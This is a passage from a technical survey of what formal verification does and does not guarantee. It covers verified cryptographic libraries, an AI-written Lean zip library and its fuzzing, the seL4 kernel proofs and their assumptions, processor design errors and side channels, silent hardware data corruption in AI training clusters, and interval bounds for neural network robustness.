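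The summary also describes how to audit a verified library with ordinary text-search tools. The auditor looks for files that the build accepts without proof, compares the formal specifications with the published standards, confirms that the proofs run, and checks the project's public claims against its build settings. An auditor following this procedure would have found the contradiction between libcrux's status page and its build.

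The public documentation for mlkem-native, an ML-KEM library in C that engineers at Amazon helped to launch, describes the limits of the library's verification in detail. It lists the remaining risks and possible improvements under each of three questions: whether the specification expresses what people want, whether the formal model matches the real system, and whether the proof tools are trustworthy.

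According to the mlkem-native documentation, the proofs about the library's C code cover memory errors, integer overflow and similar faults, but they do not show that the code computes ML-KEM correctly. Separate proofs about the assembly code for ARM and x86 processors show that it computes correct results and that its timing does not depend on secret data. Anyone who reads only that mlkem-native is "formally verified" could easily assume that both kinds of proof cover the whole library.

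The connection between the two sets of proofs is another weak point. One assembly routine is proved to produce outputs between −23,594 and 23,594 if its inputs are between −8,191 and 8,191. The C code that calls it is verified with a different tool, which needs its own statement of these limits. People copy the limits by hand, so a small mistake could leave two valid but incompatible proofs. The developers reduce this risk with comments on both sides and tests that check the limits at run time.

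The assembly proofs in mlkem-native are about exact sequences of bytes. A different assembler can turn the same source into different bytes, and the project has no systematic check that users end up with the bytes in the proof.

Testing can also compare whole libraries. *cross checking post quantum kem part 2* describes about 181 million test calls across five ML-KEM implementations, including libcrux and mlkem-native, with no disagreements. This is good evidence that the libraries agree on the machines and inputs tested. The tests would not have revealed the 2025 ARM bug unless someone had run them on an affected processor.

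Another approach is to verify the machine code directly. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google to prove security properties of Signal's library this way, so the proofs do not depend on the correctness of the compiler or of a translation from Rust. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions that people still have to trust.

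### lean-zip

In April 2026 a researcher tested lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library that ten AI agents had written and verified in Lean. Its main theorem, which de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, presents as an example of AI-written verified software, says that

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

for every compression level and any data smaller than 1,073,741,824 bytes. By itself this does not show that lean-zip uses the zlib format, because a pair of functions that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it. The agents' program had also passed zlib's test suite, which is separate evidence about the format. Nor does the theorem say what decompression does with a damaged or malicious file.

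*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test in which the researcher removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent looking for bugs would not give up on code it knew to be verified. The agent, a version of Claude, then used fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically altered inputs to find failures. Sixteen fuzzers completed 105,823,818 runs in about 19 hours. The agent also wrote 48 malicious files by hand, modelled on known attacks on zlib.

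It found no memory errors in the verified application code, but it did find one in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program needs. To store n bytes, the runtime allocated 24 + n bytes, with the extra 24 for bookkeeping. The sum had to fit in 64 bits. A ZIP file of only 156 bytes could trigger an overflow:

1. The file falsely claims to contain 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes of compressed data, the largest number that fits in 64 bits.
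2. The runtime adds 24. The true sum is 2⁶⁴ + 23, so only 23 remains after the overflow.
3. The runtime allocates about 23 bytes of memory, but then tries to read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into it.
4. The data runs past the end of the allocated memory and can overwrite whatever comes next.

When the post appeared, this bug affected every version of Lean 4, and a fix was awaiting approval. The bug is the same kind of error as the binary search bug in Java's library.

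The other bug was in lean-zip's own archive parser, which reads ZIP headers. The developers had proved nothing about this parser. It requested as much memory as the size given in the header, without checking that size. A small file with a header size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program first compares the header size with the size of the actual file.

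The clean result for the verified code is impressive, but the experiment mostly tested the Lean language, which prevents most memory errors in any program, verified or not. The tools mainly checked for crashes and memory errors, so they could have missed a decompressor that returned the wrong data without crashing. The round-trip theorem rules out that error for files that lean-zip compressed.

### How far the pattern goes

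| Study | Search | Bugs in running code | Specification, proof or tool bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fonseca and colleagues | Three research prototypes, more than eight months | 11, including a verified function that ran out of memory | 5 |
| Kobeissi | Libraries from one company | 9, all in unverified code | 4 |
| *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* | One AI-written program, about 19 hours of fuzzing | 2, in the runtime and an unverified parser | None reported |

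These searches found no program that gave a wrong answer its checked proof had ruled out. Csmith's tests of CompCert gave a similar result. Fonseca and colleagues suggest this is because a verified component can violate its specification only if a mistake in the code is matched by one in the specification or the verifier, whereas in unverified code one mistake is enough. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code of the three prototypes, had no shim-layer bugs.

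The searches cannot show how much more reliable verified code is. Kobeissi's audit method starts by looking for code and proofs that nobody has checked, so it was likely to find bugs there. The fuzzing of lean-zip was brief and could detect only some kinds of error. Fonseca and colleagues searched the protocols hardest, but they studied only three prototypes, which had few users. Developers also tend to verify parts with a clear mathematical definition, which may be easier to get right than code that deals with networks and file formats.

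HACL\* comes closest to a comparison within one system. Its small unverified part produced more reported bugs than the specifications behind its verified part, which is about 75 times as large. But users report the bugs they notice, and a byte-order error that breaks every message is much easier to notice than an arithmetic error that affects one input in a billion.

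## seL4: one proof chain and its assumptions

A kernel runs in the processor's privileged mode, so a bug in it can damage anything else on the machine. seL4 limits this risk by being a microkernel. It manages memory, running programs and the messages between them, and leaves device drivers, file systems and networking to ordinary programs. It controls access with capabilities. Each capability is a token that identifies one object, such as a page of memory, and specifies what its holder may do with it.

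### Three descriptions of one kernel

Klein, Andronick and colleagues present the original proof in *seL4*. It relates three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification defines what each operation does. The executable specification, which began as a Haskell prototype, defines how the kernel does it. The C code does the same work with pointers and tightly packed data for speed.

The scheduler, which picks the next thread (a running task), shows how the three levels differ. Suppose thread A has priority 5, thread B has priority 3, and both are ready to run. The abstract specification allows the kernel to choose A, B or the idle thread, which does nothing. The executable specification searches the queues from the highest priority down, so it must choose A. The C code must also choose A and keep its linked lists of waiting threads intact.

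One proof shows that the executable specification refines the abstract one, and another shows that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code refines the abstract specification. Both are simulation proofs, which here match each step of the lower-level description with a permitted step of the higher-level one. Both model user programs as able to change any memory they can access in any way, so the result covers faulty and malicious programs.

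The combined theorem is weaker than the second proof alone. A kernel that always chose the idle thread would satisfy the abstract specification of the scheduler, even though it would never run a program. The executable specification rules this out, so anyone who depends on priorities has to read that specification as well.

| Description | Size | Proof that it refines the description above |
|---|---|---|
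| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines of Isabelle | None |
| Executable specification | 5,700 lines of Haskell, 13,000 in Isabelle | 110,000 lines, 8 person-years |
| C code | 8,700 lines | 55,000 lines, 3 person-years |

The proof covers about 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C, leaving out code that runs only when the system starts. Designing and writing the kernel and its specifications took about 2.5 person-years, while the proofs took 11 and reusable tools and libraries took another 9. Klein and colleagues estimated that the proofs for a similar kernel would take about 6 person-years. Heiser (2026) reports in *seL4* that the proofs have since grown from 200,000 lines, including libraries, to well over a million.

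Proving the first refinement led to about 500 changes in the two specifications, about half of which related to errors in the design or algorithms. Proving the second uncovered 160 bugs in the C code, only 16 of which were also found by testing, early use or static analysis. Most of the C bugs were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or missed updates, but many could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole.

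### From the specification to security

Functional correctness means that the kernel follows its specification, but the specification could itself permit insecure behaviour. The developers therefore proved security properties of the specification and used refinement to show that they also hold for the code.

Integrity means that a program cannot change data without authority. In simplified form, suppose the kernel moves from state s to state s′ while handling a call from program A. Every location x that A has no authority to change must keep its value:

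s′(x) = s(x).

This is a safety property, so if the abstract specification has it, the C code has it too.

Confidentiality means that a program cannot learn data without authority. Its definition compares two runs whose starting states differ only in data hidden from program B. After the same operation, everything B can see must still be the same in both.

Refinement does not automatically preserve confidentiality. Suppose a specification allows an operation to return either 0 or 1. An implementation that always returns one party's secret bit refines that specification but reveals the secret to another. The specification must therefore leave no choice that an implementation could base on a secret.

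Scheduling can create such a leak. If B ran early whenever A had nothing to do, B could detect when A was busy. seL4's confidentiality proof applies between groups of threads called domains, which take turns on a schedule. The proof used to require one fixed schedule for the system's lifetime. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, extended the proof to systems that load new schedules as they run. A system can now give its domains long turns while it starts up and shorter ones afterwards.

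Both security theorems also require the system to be set up correctly. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, integrity fails if the designer gives two supposedly isolated components write access to each other. On some configurations, developers can describe the intended access rights in a language called capDL, and a verified program sets up the system to match, but the designer still has to decide correctly which access to grant. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Proofcraft's chief executive, Andronick, warns that building on a verified kernel does not by itself make a system isolated or verified.

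### Matching the binary to the C code

The original proof ended at the C code and assumed that GCC compiled it correctly. Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2018), in *Verification of the GCC-generated binary of the seL4 microkernel*, explain how they removed that assumption through translation validation:

1. Isabelle reads the C source and gives it a mathematical meaning. A tool turns each function into a graph whose nodes assign values, test conditions or call other functions. A proof in Isabelle connects the graph to the C.
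2. GCC compiles and links the kernel as usual. A second tool, working in HOL4, takes the instructions from the finished binary and looks up their effects in Anthony Fox's model of the ARM architecture. It combines these effects into another graph and proves that the graph matches the instructions.
3. A search program looks for an argument that the two graphs compute the same results, and a separate program checks the argument. Both rely on automatic solvers, which try to find an input on which the graphs differ.

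One of their examples is a function that averages two unsigned 32-bit integers, i and j, by returning (i + j) / 2. GCC compiles it to three instructions, which add the two registers, shift the result right by one bit, and return. Shifting an unsigned number right by one bit halves it, so the graphs agree for every pair of inputs.

The match does not show that the function computes an average. If the sum overflows, as in the binary search bug, the C code and the binary return the same wrong answer.

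Loops are harder because GCC often rearranges them. It may copy a loop's body so that one pass through the machine-code loop corresponds to two passes through the source loop. The search program examines the first few passes, proposes a correspondence between the two loops and tries to prove it by induction. In an early version of the tool, the first plausible candidate worked for 33 of 43 loops, while the hardest loop took 84 attempts.

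The comparison also depends on the proof about the C code. That proof rules out undefined behaviour, such as reading through a null pointer, so the solvers can assume, as GCC does, that it never happens.

Compiler settings affect how much the tool can check. The early version matched 234 of 260 functions in 59 minutes at GCC's -O1 optimisation level. At -O2, it matched 145 of 225 in over four hours. Of the rest, 18 failed the comparison, and the tool stopped without a result on 62, mostly because GCC had merged hand-written machine operations into the surrounding C functions. The second version handles such code and covers the whole binary except the paths into and out of the kernel.

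The seL4 proofs no longer assume that the compiler and linker are correct, provided that the build is supported and uses the right settings. The tool examines the linked binary, so a harmful compiler or linker error should make a comparison fail. The comparison also checks the developers' interpretation of C, because a binary based on an incompatible interpretation would not match. Users still have to trust the processor model and the proof tools, including the solvers Z3 and SONOLAR, which provide less assurance than Isabelle or HOL4.

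### What the proofs assume

**Assembly code.** About 340 lines of ARM assembly handle kernel entry and exit and operate some hardware directly. Other architectures have a similar amount. If this code fails to save or restore a register, one program can affect another's data. Developers review it by hand.

A mistake of this kind affected verified Arm configurations until July 2026. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) reports that the kernel did not properly switch a register called PAR_EL1 between threads. With the right timing, one guest operating system could overwrite the value that another was about to read. The fault had existed on 64-bit Arm since version 9.0.0. Proofcraft completed an integrity proof for that architecture in 2025, and the proof remained valid because it assumes that switching between threads works.

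About 1,200 lines of boot code load the kernel's initial state. The proofs assume that this state satisfies a large set of invariants (facts that must always hold), such as "no two kernel objects overlap in memory", and show that later operations preserve them. If the boot code created overlapping objects, the later guarantees would rest on a false assumption. Developers review this code by hand, and they once proved an earlier version correct down to an executable specification. Version 16.0.0 added more checks on the memory regions that the kernel receives at start-up.

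The seL4 proofs leave out the processor's caches, which hold copies of recently used memory, and its TLB, which stores recent translations from the addresses programs use to physical addresses. They assume that managing the caches and TLB never affects the kernel's own behaviour. The kernel must clear outdated entries at the right time, because a stale translation could let a program keep using memory that now belongs to another. For this, the developers rely on manual review and a fairly dense set of tests.

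These checks missed a critical bug on 32-bit Arm, which version 16.0.0 fixed. A program could trigger it as follows:

1. The program maps a page of memory, using a page table that it also controls.
2. It removes the page table. The page is no longer accessible, but the program's capability still records it as mapped.
3. It asks the kernel to clean the cache for that page.
4. The kernel does not check whether the page is still mapped. The processor raises a fault inside the kernel, and the whole system crashes.

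The bug was in every earlier version, including verified ones. Klein and colleagues had written that nothing could crash the kernel as long as their assumptions held, but in this case one of them did not. Systems built with Microkit or CAmkES, two frameworks for fixed system designs, do not give their components the capabilities needed for this attack, but more flexible systems may.

**The kernel's own use of address translation.** The kernel also reaches memory through translated addresses, but the proofs treat its memory as a simple, stable array of bytes. To justify this, the developers listed the conditions the kernel must satisfy and proved each one, but no theorem shows that the list is complete. If they missed a condition, the kernel could write to a different physical location from the one in the proof. Address translation also protects programs from each other, and that protection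 is fully verified apart from the hardware operations above.

Some devices, such as network cards, use direct memory access to write to memory without going through the processor. A faulty driver could tell such a device to overwrite the kernel. The proofs assume that no device does this, so the drivers of these devices must be verified separately. Many systems instead use an IOMMU, hardware that restricts which memory a device can reach. According to Heiser, LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, uses one to contain unmodified Linux drivers. But the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* states that no verified configuration covers the IOMMU or its Arm equivalent, so this containment depends on unverified code.

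seL4's confidentiality proof covers data stored in the kernel but not timing side channels, so a program could still learn a secret by measuring time. The ARM isolation theorem that Murray and van Oorschot examined has the same gap. seL4's developers know that their hardware model is incomplete in this way. The proofs of functional correctness and integrity do not need to assume that timing channels are absent.

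### Coverage in late 2026

Downloading seL4 does not necessarily provide a verified kernel, because each proof applies to particular build settings. The Foundation's list of configurations and Proofcraft's announcements together give this picture:

| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity and confidentiality | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, Sabre Lite board | Yes | Yes | Yes |
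| 32-bit Arm with virtual machine support | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes, complete since August 2026 | Not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes, with the fast path in progress | Yes | Not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality version | Yes, since June 2026 | Not listed | Not listed |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes, without the fast path | Not listed | Not listed |

The fast path is a separately optimised route through the kernel for common operations. The mixed-criticality version strictly limits each task's processor time so that critical and less critical tasks can share a machine. Its proof for 64-bit Arm is still under way.

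Only the Sabre Lite configuration has the full set of listed proofs, including system initialisation. Even on the same 32-bit Arm architecture, the Foundation lists only functional correctness for the IMX8MM-EVK board. Heiser notes that the validation tools also connect to a formal RISC-V specification, but the Foundation does not list binary correctness for the RISC-V configuration.

No proof covers seL4 running on several processor cores, the usual configuration of a modern server or laptop. Proofcraft is working on a design in which each core runs its own copy of seL4. Virtual machine support on x86 and the interfaces for debugging and performance measurement are also unverified.

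The work needed to update proofs helps explain these limits. Klein and colleagues took a day to add a call that combined several existing ones, and less than a week to update the proof. A different change altered less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions throughout the kernel, and repairing the proof took about one person-year. Developers can therefore release a feature well before anyone has verified it.

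### Bugs outside the proofs

The seL4 Foundation reports no functional correctness defects in verified code since the first proof was completed in 2009, and no integrity defects since the integrity proof was completed. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every unverified part of verified configurations: hardware assumptions, compiler assumptions and boot code.

This record supports the proofs, though the Foundation counts neither the cache crash nor the register leak against the verified code, because it treats both as failures of assumptions. That is fair when judging the proofs, but someone choosing a kernel also needs to know how often verified configurations fail for any reason. The cache crash affected the configuration with the most proofs.

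Unverified configurations have had more serious problems:

- The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) fixed a null-pointer error that could crash Arm systems using both several cores and virtual machines. Developers had generally assumed that this combination worked.
- The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) fixed a crash in x86 virtual machine support that had been present since version 4.0.0. Mathieu Mirmont of Neutrality, a company building a cloud platform on seL4, found it.
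- Version 16.0.0 fixed an error that let a malicious virtual machine and its monitoring program run code of their choice inside the kernel on x86. It affected versions 13.0.0 to 15.0.0.

Extending the proofs also uncovers bugs. While proving integrity on 64-bit Arm, Ryan Barry found that the kernel could undo a virtual machine monitor's changes to timer registers. Alison Felizzi found the same fault independently. Work on the mixed-criticality proofs exposed several of the problems fixed in version 16.0.0.

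For version 17.0.0, released later in 2026, the developers audited code that the proofs do not cover in verified configurations, and fixed problems in unverified ones. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* credits Anthropic with reporting a number of the issues, some of which affected security.

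## Where hardware departs from its model

A proof about machine code goes no further than a model of the processor's instruction set. The model's state consists of registers, memory and a program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction. Each instruction has a rule that describes how it changes this state. For an "add" instruction, the rule puts the sum of two registers into a third and advances the program counter. The proof applies these rules one instruction at a time.

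Real processors overlap instructions and often reorder them for speed. Their designers promise only that registers and memory end up as if the instructions had run one by one. A chip can depart from the model in three ways:

- **Design error.** The circuit gives a wrong result for some instruction, on every chip made from that design.
- **Behaviour outside the model.** Every result is correct, but the chip also does something the model leaves out, such as taking longer for some secret values than for others.
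- **Physical fault.** The design is right, but one particular chip is defective, or something disturbs its memory.

### Design errors in two RISC-V processors

The official RISC-V manuals are mostly prose, so designers have to interpret them. Jia, You and colleagues (2026), in *VSPECTOR*, used a language model to compare the manuals with the source code of two open-source processors, CVA6 and XiangShan:

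1. The language model split four manuals, about 296,000 words in total, into separate rules.
2. It searched each processor's code for the lines that implement each relevant rule and judged whether they broke it. It checked 5,685 rules, counting a rule twice if it applied to both processors, and suspected 1,083 violations.
3. The same model reviewed each suspicion against the full manuals and then against the full code. This left 217.
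4. Two of the researchers independently labelled each of the 217 and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged 148 to be real.

The 148 violations came from 73 distinct bugs, because many shared a cause. Other people had already reported or fixed 31 of them. By 9 September 2026, the processors' developers had fixed 19 of the 42 new bugs and confirmed another 11. They had not confirmed the other 12, which the researchers judged to be bugs from their own reading of the manuals and code. The checking cost $909 in model usage.

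One of the fixed bugs affected CVA6's "store-conditional" instruction, which programs use to update shared data safely. The instruction should write to memory only if nothing else has interfered, and report whether it did. In some circumstances CVA6 wrote the value but reported failure. Suppose a program adds 1 to a shared counter that holds 7. It writes 8, receives the failure report and tries again. This time it reads 8 and writes 9, so the counter has gone up by 2, whereas a proof based on the instruction set model would show that it goes up by 1.

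Another fixed bug, in XiangShan, could undermine the separation between virtual machines. The processor stores recent address translations and labels them with the virtual machine's 14-bit number. When the controlling software changes a machine's memory, it executes an instruction that discards the old translations. The processor should ignore any higher bits in the number this instruction supplies, but it compared 16 bits. If the instruction specified machine 5 with the next higher bit also set, the processor searched for machine 16,389 (16,384 + 5), found nothing and kept the old translations. The manual also says that software should set the extra bits to zero, and software that does so would never trigger the bug.

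Only six of the 42 new bugs cause a legal instruction to produce a wrong result or update. The others involve control registers, interrupts, address translation, debugging and invalid instructions that the processor accepts. These features matter more to a proof about a kernel than to one about an ordinary application. The study found the bugs in source code and did not test manufactured chips.

Designers usually look for such bugs by running random programs on both the processor design and a software simulator, then comparing the results. DiveFuzz, a recent tool of this kind, ran for 24 hours on each processor and found two of the 73 bugs. To find out why the method misses so many, Jia and colleagues checked XiangShan's 25 bugs against its simulator. Nine were in the simulator too, so both gave the same wrong answer. Seven involved features that the simulator leaves out or copies from the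 processor. The comparison could have caught the other nine, but only with carefully constructed programs. DiveFuzz also found four bugs that the language model had missed, so the two designs have more than 73 bugs.

### The Viper dispute

A proof that the circuit refines the instruction set would rule out design errors of this kind for all programs, as Lee and Kang's proof does for their RISC-V cores. An early attempt at such a proof was for Viper, the British microprocessor whose abstract descriptions Cohn found errors in. The attempt led to a dispute over what Viper's makers could claim.

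In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie describes the Viper chip as a response to the fear that chips too complex to test exhaustively might contain undetected bugs. Its developers set out to specify it mathematically and prove formally that the detailed design implemented the specification. Viper was greeted as a triumph for British computer science.

Cohn's machine-checked proofs covered the upper levels of the design, from the instructions down to a "block model" of registers and functional units, but not the logic gates. The designers had checked the gate level by a different method that relied heavily on human care, and they later replaced that method with an automatic tool. In the report on the block model, Cohn discussed the limits of the word "verification" and warned against using it carelessly. The proofs showed how certain descriptions of Viper were related, under stated assumptions,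 but did not establish that the gate-level design or the chips were correct.

Brock and Hunt (1991) examined the claim that Viper was mathematically verified down to its gates. They found too little evidence to conclude that anyone had proved that the gate-level design implemented the instruction-level specification.

By then Teknis, an Australian company and Viper's first commercial user, had threatened legal action, according to a press report that Windley (1990) circulated on a mailing list. Teknis was building a control system for railway signals and crossings. It accused the Ministry of Defence of misrepresenting the chip, and it also threatened Charter Technologies, which held the commercial licence. Charter later sued the ministry but went into liquidation before the case came to trial, so no court ruled on what counts as a proof.

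The ministry defended Viper in Parliament in May 1991, saying that the Cambridge criticisms concerned the rigour of the proof process and adding, "To date, no errors have been found in the VIPER design" (Hansard, 1991). That does not answer Brock and Hunt, because a design can have no known errors without having been proved correct. A buyer of a chip for railway signals would want to know whether the seller was offering a proof or only the absence of known errors.

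### Proofs from the program to the circuit

Viper's proofs had left a gap between the instructions and the circuit. Later projects closed it and connected the result to proofs about software. In 2019 Andreas Lööw, Ramana Kumar and colleagues did this for CakeML, a compiler that compiles itself inside a proof assistant. They designed a small instruction set, Silver, and a processor for it in Verilog, a standard language for describing circuits. They then proved theorems about particular programs, including a word counter and the CakeML compiler itself.

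For the word counter, the theorem assumes that the compiled program and its input are in the right places in memory. Under that assumption, the Verilog processor eventually halts, and the output is the correct word count unless the processor reports an error such as running out of memory. The compiler and the instruction set model are only intermediate steps, so the conclusion does not depend on anyone judging them correct.

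Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues at MIT verified an embedded system that switches a light on or off in response to network packets. They proved that every sequence of messages between the processor and the devices around it is the beginning of an allowed sequence, which consists of a start-up phase followed by any number of rounds. In each round, the system either receives a valid command and sets the light accordingly, receives an invalid packet and ignores it, or finds no packet. An attacker therefore can't use a malformed packet to make the processor do anything else. However, like other theorems about finite behaviours, the theorem would also hold for a processor that froze after starting up.

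Both projects ran their designs on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can configure to act as a chosen circuit. Several things below the circuit description remain assumptions:

- The formal meaning of the circuit language matches the way the design tools interpret it.
- Those tools correctly turn the description into gates and wires, or into settings for an FPGA.
- Signals settle before the next tick of the clock, at the voltages and temperatures the chip meets in use.
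- Memory and other devices follow the interface that the proof assumes.
- The individual chip has no defect.

Engineers can also prove some items on this list. Lööw, for example, later built a verified tool that translates Verilog into a lower-level circuit. Only testing and monitoring can support the last item.

### Speculation and leakage contracts

Even a processor that meets its instruction set specification exactly can reveal secrets. When a program reaches a branch, such as a test of whether an index lies inside an array, a fast processor predicts the outcome and keeps executing. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results and takes the other path. By then, it may have read a secret from outside the array and used it to choose which memory address to read next.

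Registers and memory end up as the contract requires, but the cache may now contain data from the address that depended on the secret. Reading cached data is faster, so an attacker who measures reading times can work out which address the processor used. The Spectre attacks, published in 2018, work this way. They violate no rule in the instruction set model, because the model includes neither caches nor timing.

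A leakage contract adds the missing rules by listing, for each instruction, the facts that may influence timing. *Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) verifies a processor against such a contract. Like the usual definition of constant-time code, the contract lets a program's timing reveal its branches and memory addresses, but the timing of an addition must not depend on the numbers added.

A multiplication circuit can save time by returning 0 after one clock cycle if either input is 0. The contract allows this, so the timing may reveal whether an input is 0, and programmers must ensure that this doesn't depend on secrets. A circuit that was also faster for small numbers would break the contract. The proofs for the cryptographic library HACL\* assume that multiplication always takes the same time, which is false on some ARM and older Intel-compatible processors.

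The property to prove connects the program's leakage with the chip's. As before, Leak(p, s) is what a program leaks with public data p and secret s, but the contract now decides what counts as a leak. Let Obs(p, s) be what an attacker can observe on the processor's external wires in every clock cycle. For every p, the processor must satisfy:

if Leak(p, s) = Leak(p, s′) for all s and s′, then Obs(p, s) = Obs(p, s′) for all s and s′.

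Constant-time programming establishes the "if" part, and the hardware proof establishes the rest. As with seL4's confidentiality, refinement alone is not enough, because a secret could determine at which permitted moment a chip responds to an interrupt. Lau and colleagues therefore require such choices to depend only on public information.

The proof compares the processor with a "shadow" copy whose data memory contains dummy values. At each branch, memory access or multiplication, the copy receives only the information that the contract reveals, such as the address. The proof shows that the two always have the same timing. Since the copy never has the secrets, the real processor's timing cannot depend on them.

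The researchers also found an omission in their first contract. When an interrupt occurs, the processor jumps to an address stored in a special register, so writing a secret there affects what the processor does next. The contract had not listed such writes as revealing information, and they couldn't finish the proof until they added them. Earlier work on constant-time RISC-V software had the same omission.

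Lau and colleagues then took an existing C program for the Salsa20 cipher, compiled it with ordinary tools and ran a verified analysis on the binary. Their final theorem shows that the signals an attacker can observe are the same whatever the key and message. It does not rely on the compiler, or even on the accuracy of the RISC-V model, but it does not show that the program encrypts correctly.

The processor is still much simpler than a commercial one. It runs a single thread and supports only some RISC-V instructions. It fetches instructions along a guessed path but does not execute them until the guess is confirmed, which avoids the most dangerous kind of speculation. The proof assumes a simple memory whose response time does not depend on the stored data, so it does not cover a real cache system. It also excludes attacks that measure power consumption. A 200-line program that prints the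 circuit in a standard hardware language remains unverified.

### Physical faults

Proofs about programs and circuits assume that the chip works. Sometimes it gives a wrong answer without crashing or reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimated that about 1,000 in every million processors in Google's data centres have a manufacturing defect that can cause it. The rate varied from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 types of computing platform.

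Defective chips produce wrong outputs only occasionally. Among machine-learning accelerators that Google already knew to be faulty, the median rate was about one wrong output every 1,100 hours of checking (916,000 per billion hours). The rate for ordinary processors was similar. These errors are hard to find in advance. On one widely used server type, testing before deployment caught only 12% of the defective machines.

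Training a large AI model keeps thousands of accelerators busy for weeks, so even rare errors occur regularly. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents involving 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of monitored training at ByteDance. For a job on 10,000 GPUs, that is about one incident every eight days. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google sees such an event every one to two weeks in its clusters of TPUs, its own AI chips. It also cites Meta's report of a hardware failure every 2.78 hours on 16,000 GPUs. Silent corruption caused about 1.4% of those failures, or roughly one such failure every eight days. All these figures are lower limits, since they include only the errors that someone noticed.

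Zheng and colleagues describe a confusing case of such a fault, in which engineers started ten training runs from the same saved state on the same machines. In at least six of them, the loss, which measures the model's error, suddenly jumped, each time at a different step. A software bug would normally cause the jump at the same step each time. Engineers can spend weeks looking for a bug in correct code before they suspect a chip.

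Researchers disagree about the cause. Mitra and colleagues blame manufacturing defects rather than ordinary ageing, though some of these defects become apparent only after a period of use. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs and found that 40% first showed errors around a year after installation, which they attribute to gradual wear from heavy use. If they are right, a chip that passes every test on arrival still needs checking throughout its life.

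The errors also do not follow a simple pattern. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in a GPU's logic gates for more than three million simulator hours. Single-bit flips were a minority of the bit errors, and some faults turned a result into zero, infinity or an invalid number. A safety argument that covers only single-bit flips would therefore miss most of these errors.

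Memory can also go wrong when the processor works correctly. In DRAM, a common type of memory, repeatedly accessing one row of cells can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip bits there. A malicious program can do this on purpose in an attack called Rowhammer. seL4's integrity theorem assumes that memory changes only when something writes to it, so the theorem does not cover such an attack. Error-correcting memory helps but does not catch every error. Lei and colleagues found a GPU in which one bit of a stored number changed without triggering error correction.

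Since a proof cannot rule out physical faults, operators check calculations as they run. Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication, which has a cheap test. If C = AB, then adding up each row of C must give the same result as multiplying A by the row sums of B. For example:

- A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).
- The product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), with row sums 41 and 93.
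- The row sums of B are 11 and 15. Multiplying A by these gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.

If a faulty chip returned 54 instead of 50, the second row of C would add up to 97 and the test would fail. Lei and colleagues combined this test with comparisons of calculations that training already performs twice. Their system slowed production training by 0.86%. Of eight machines with known faults, it detected all eight and the vendor's diagnostic tests detected two. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the vendor, because these machines had already passed offline tests before they entered service. Meta's engineers report in *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) that their own check on AMD GPUs caught more than twice as much silent corruption as the vendor's tool.

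Rounding can make the two sums in the row-sum test differ slightly even on a healthy chip. When the difference looks suspicious, ByteDance's system repeats the calculation and compares the two results bit by bit. This works only if a healthy chip gives exactly the same answer each time, so the software has to add numbers in a fixed order.

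## Neural network proofs and floating-point execution

Rounding complicates proofs about neural networks as well as checks on chips. A network is a long calculation, mostly multiplications and additions, on its inputs and trained weights. Verifiers usually treat it as an exact function on real numbers, called the real-arithmetic network here. The deployed network runs the same calculation on particular software and hardware, which round at almost every step. A proof about the real-arithmetic network applies to the deployed one only if rounding cannot change the conclusion.

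### Robustness and interval bounds

The property that researchers most often try to prove is robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the network's classification. A classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest. Write class(x) for its choice on input x. The network is robust at x for a radius ε if, for every input x′,

if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then class(x′) = class(x).

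Here ‖x′ − x‖ is a distance between the two inputs, such as the largest change in any pixel. The definition does not require class(x) to be correct, which is one of the limits of robustness as a safety property.

There are far too many inputs within the radius to test one by one, so many verifiers calculate bounds instead. Suppose a neuron, one small unit of the network, computes 2a − b + 0.5, where a can be anything from 0.9 to 1.1 and b anything from 0.4 to 0.6. The output is lowest when a is smallest and b is largest, and highest in the opposite case:

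- Lowest: 2 × 0.9 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.7
- Highest: 2 × 1.1 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 2.3

Many networks then apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so leaves the interval [1.7, 2.3] unchanged. The verifier passes this interval to the next layer and repeats the calculation until it reaches the class scores. If the lowest possible score of the chosen class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the network is robust at that input.

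Interval bounds are often too wide because they ignore connections between values. If two neurons both output a, which lies in an interval of width 0.2, and a third subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives [−0.2, 0.2]. More precise verifiers track formulas, so a − a cancels. Bounds that are too wide make a verifier fail to prove some true properties, but they do not make it unsound. A complete verifier usually needs much more computation, but it proves every true property and so leaves no slack to absorb rounding errors.

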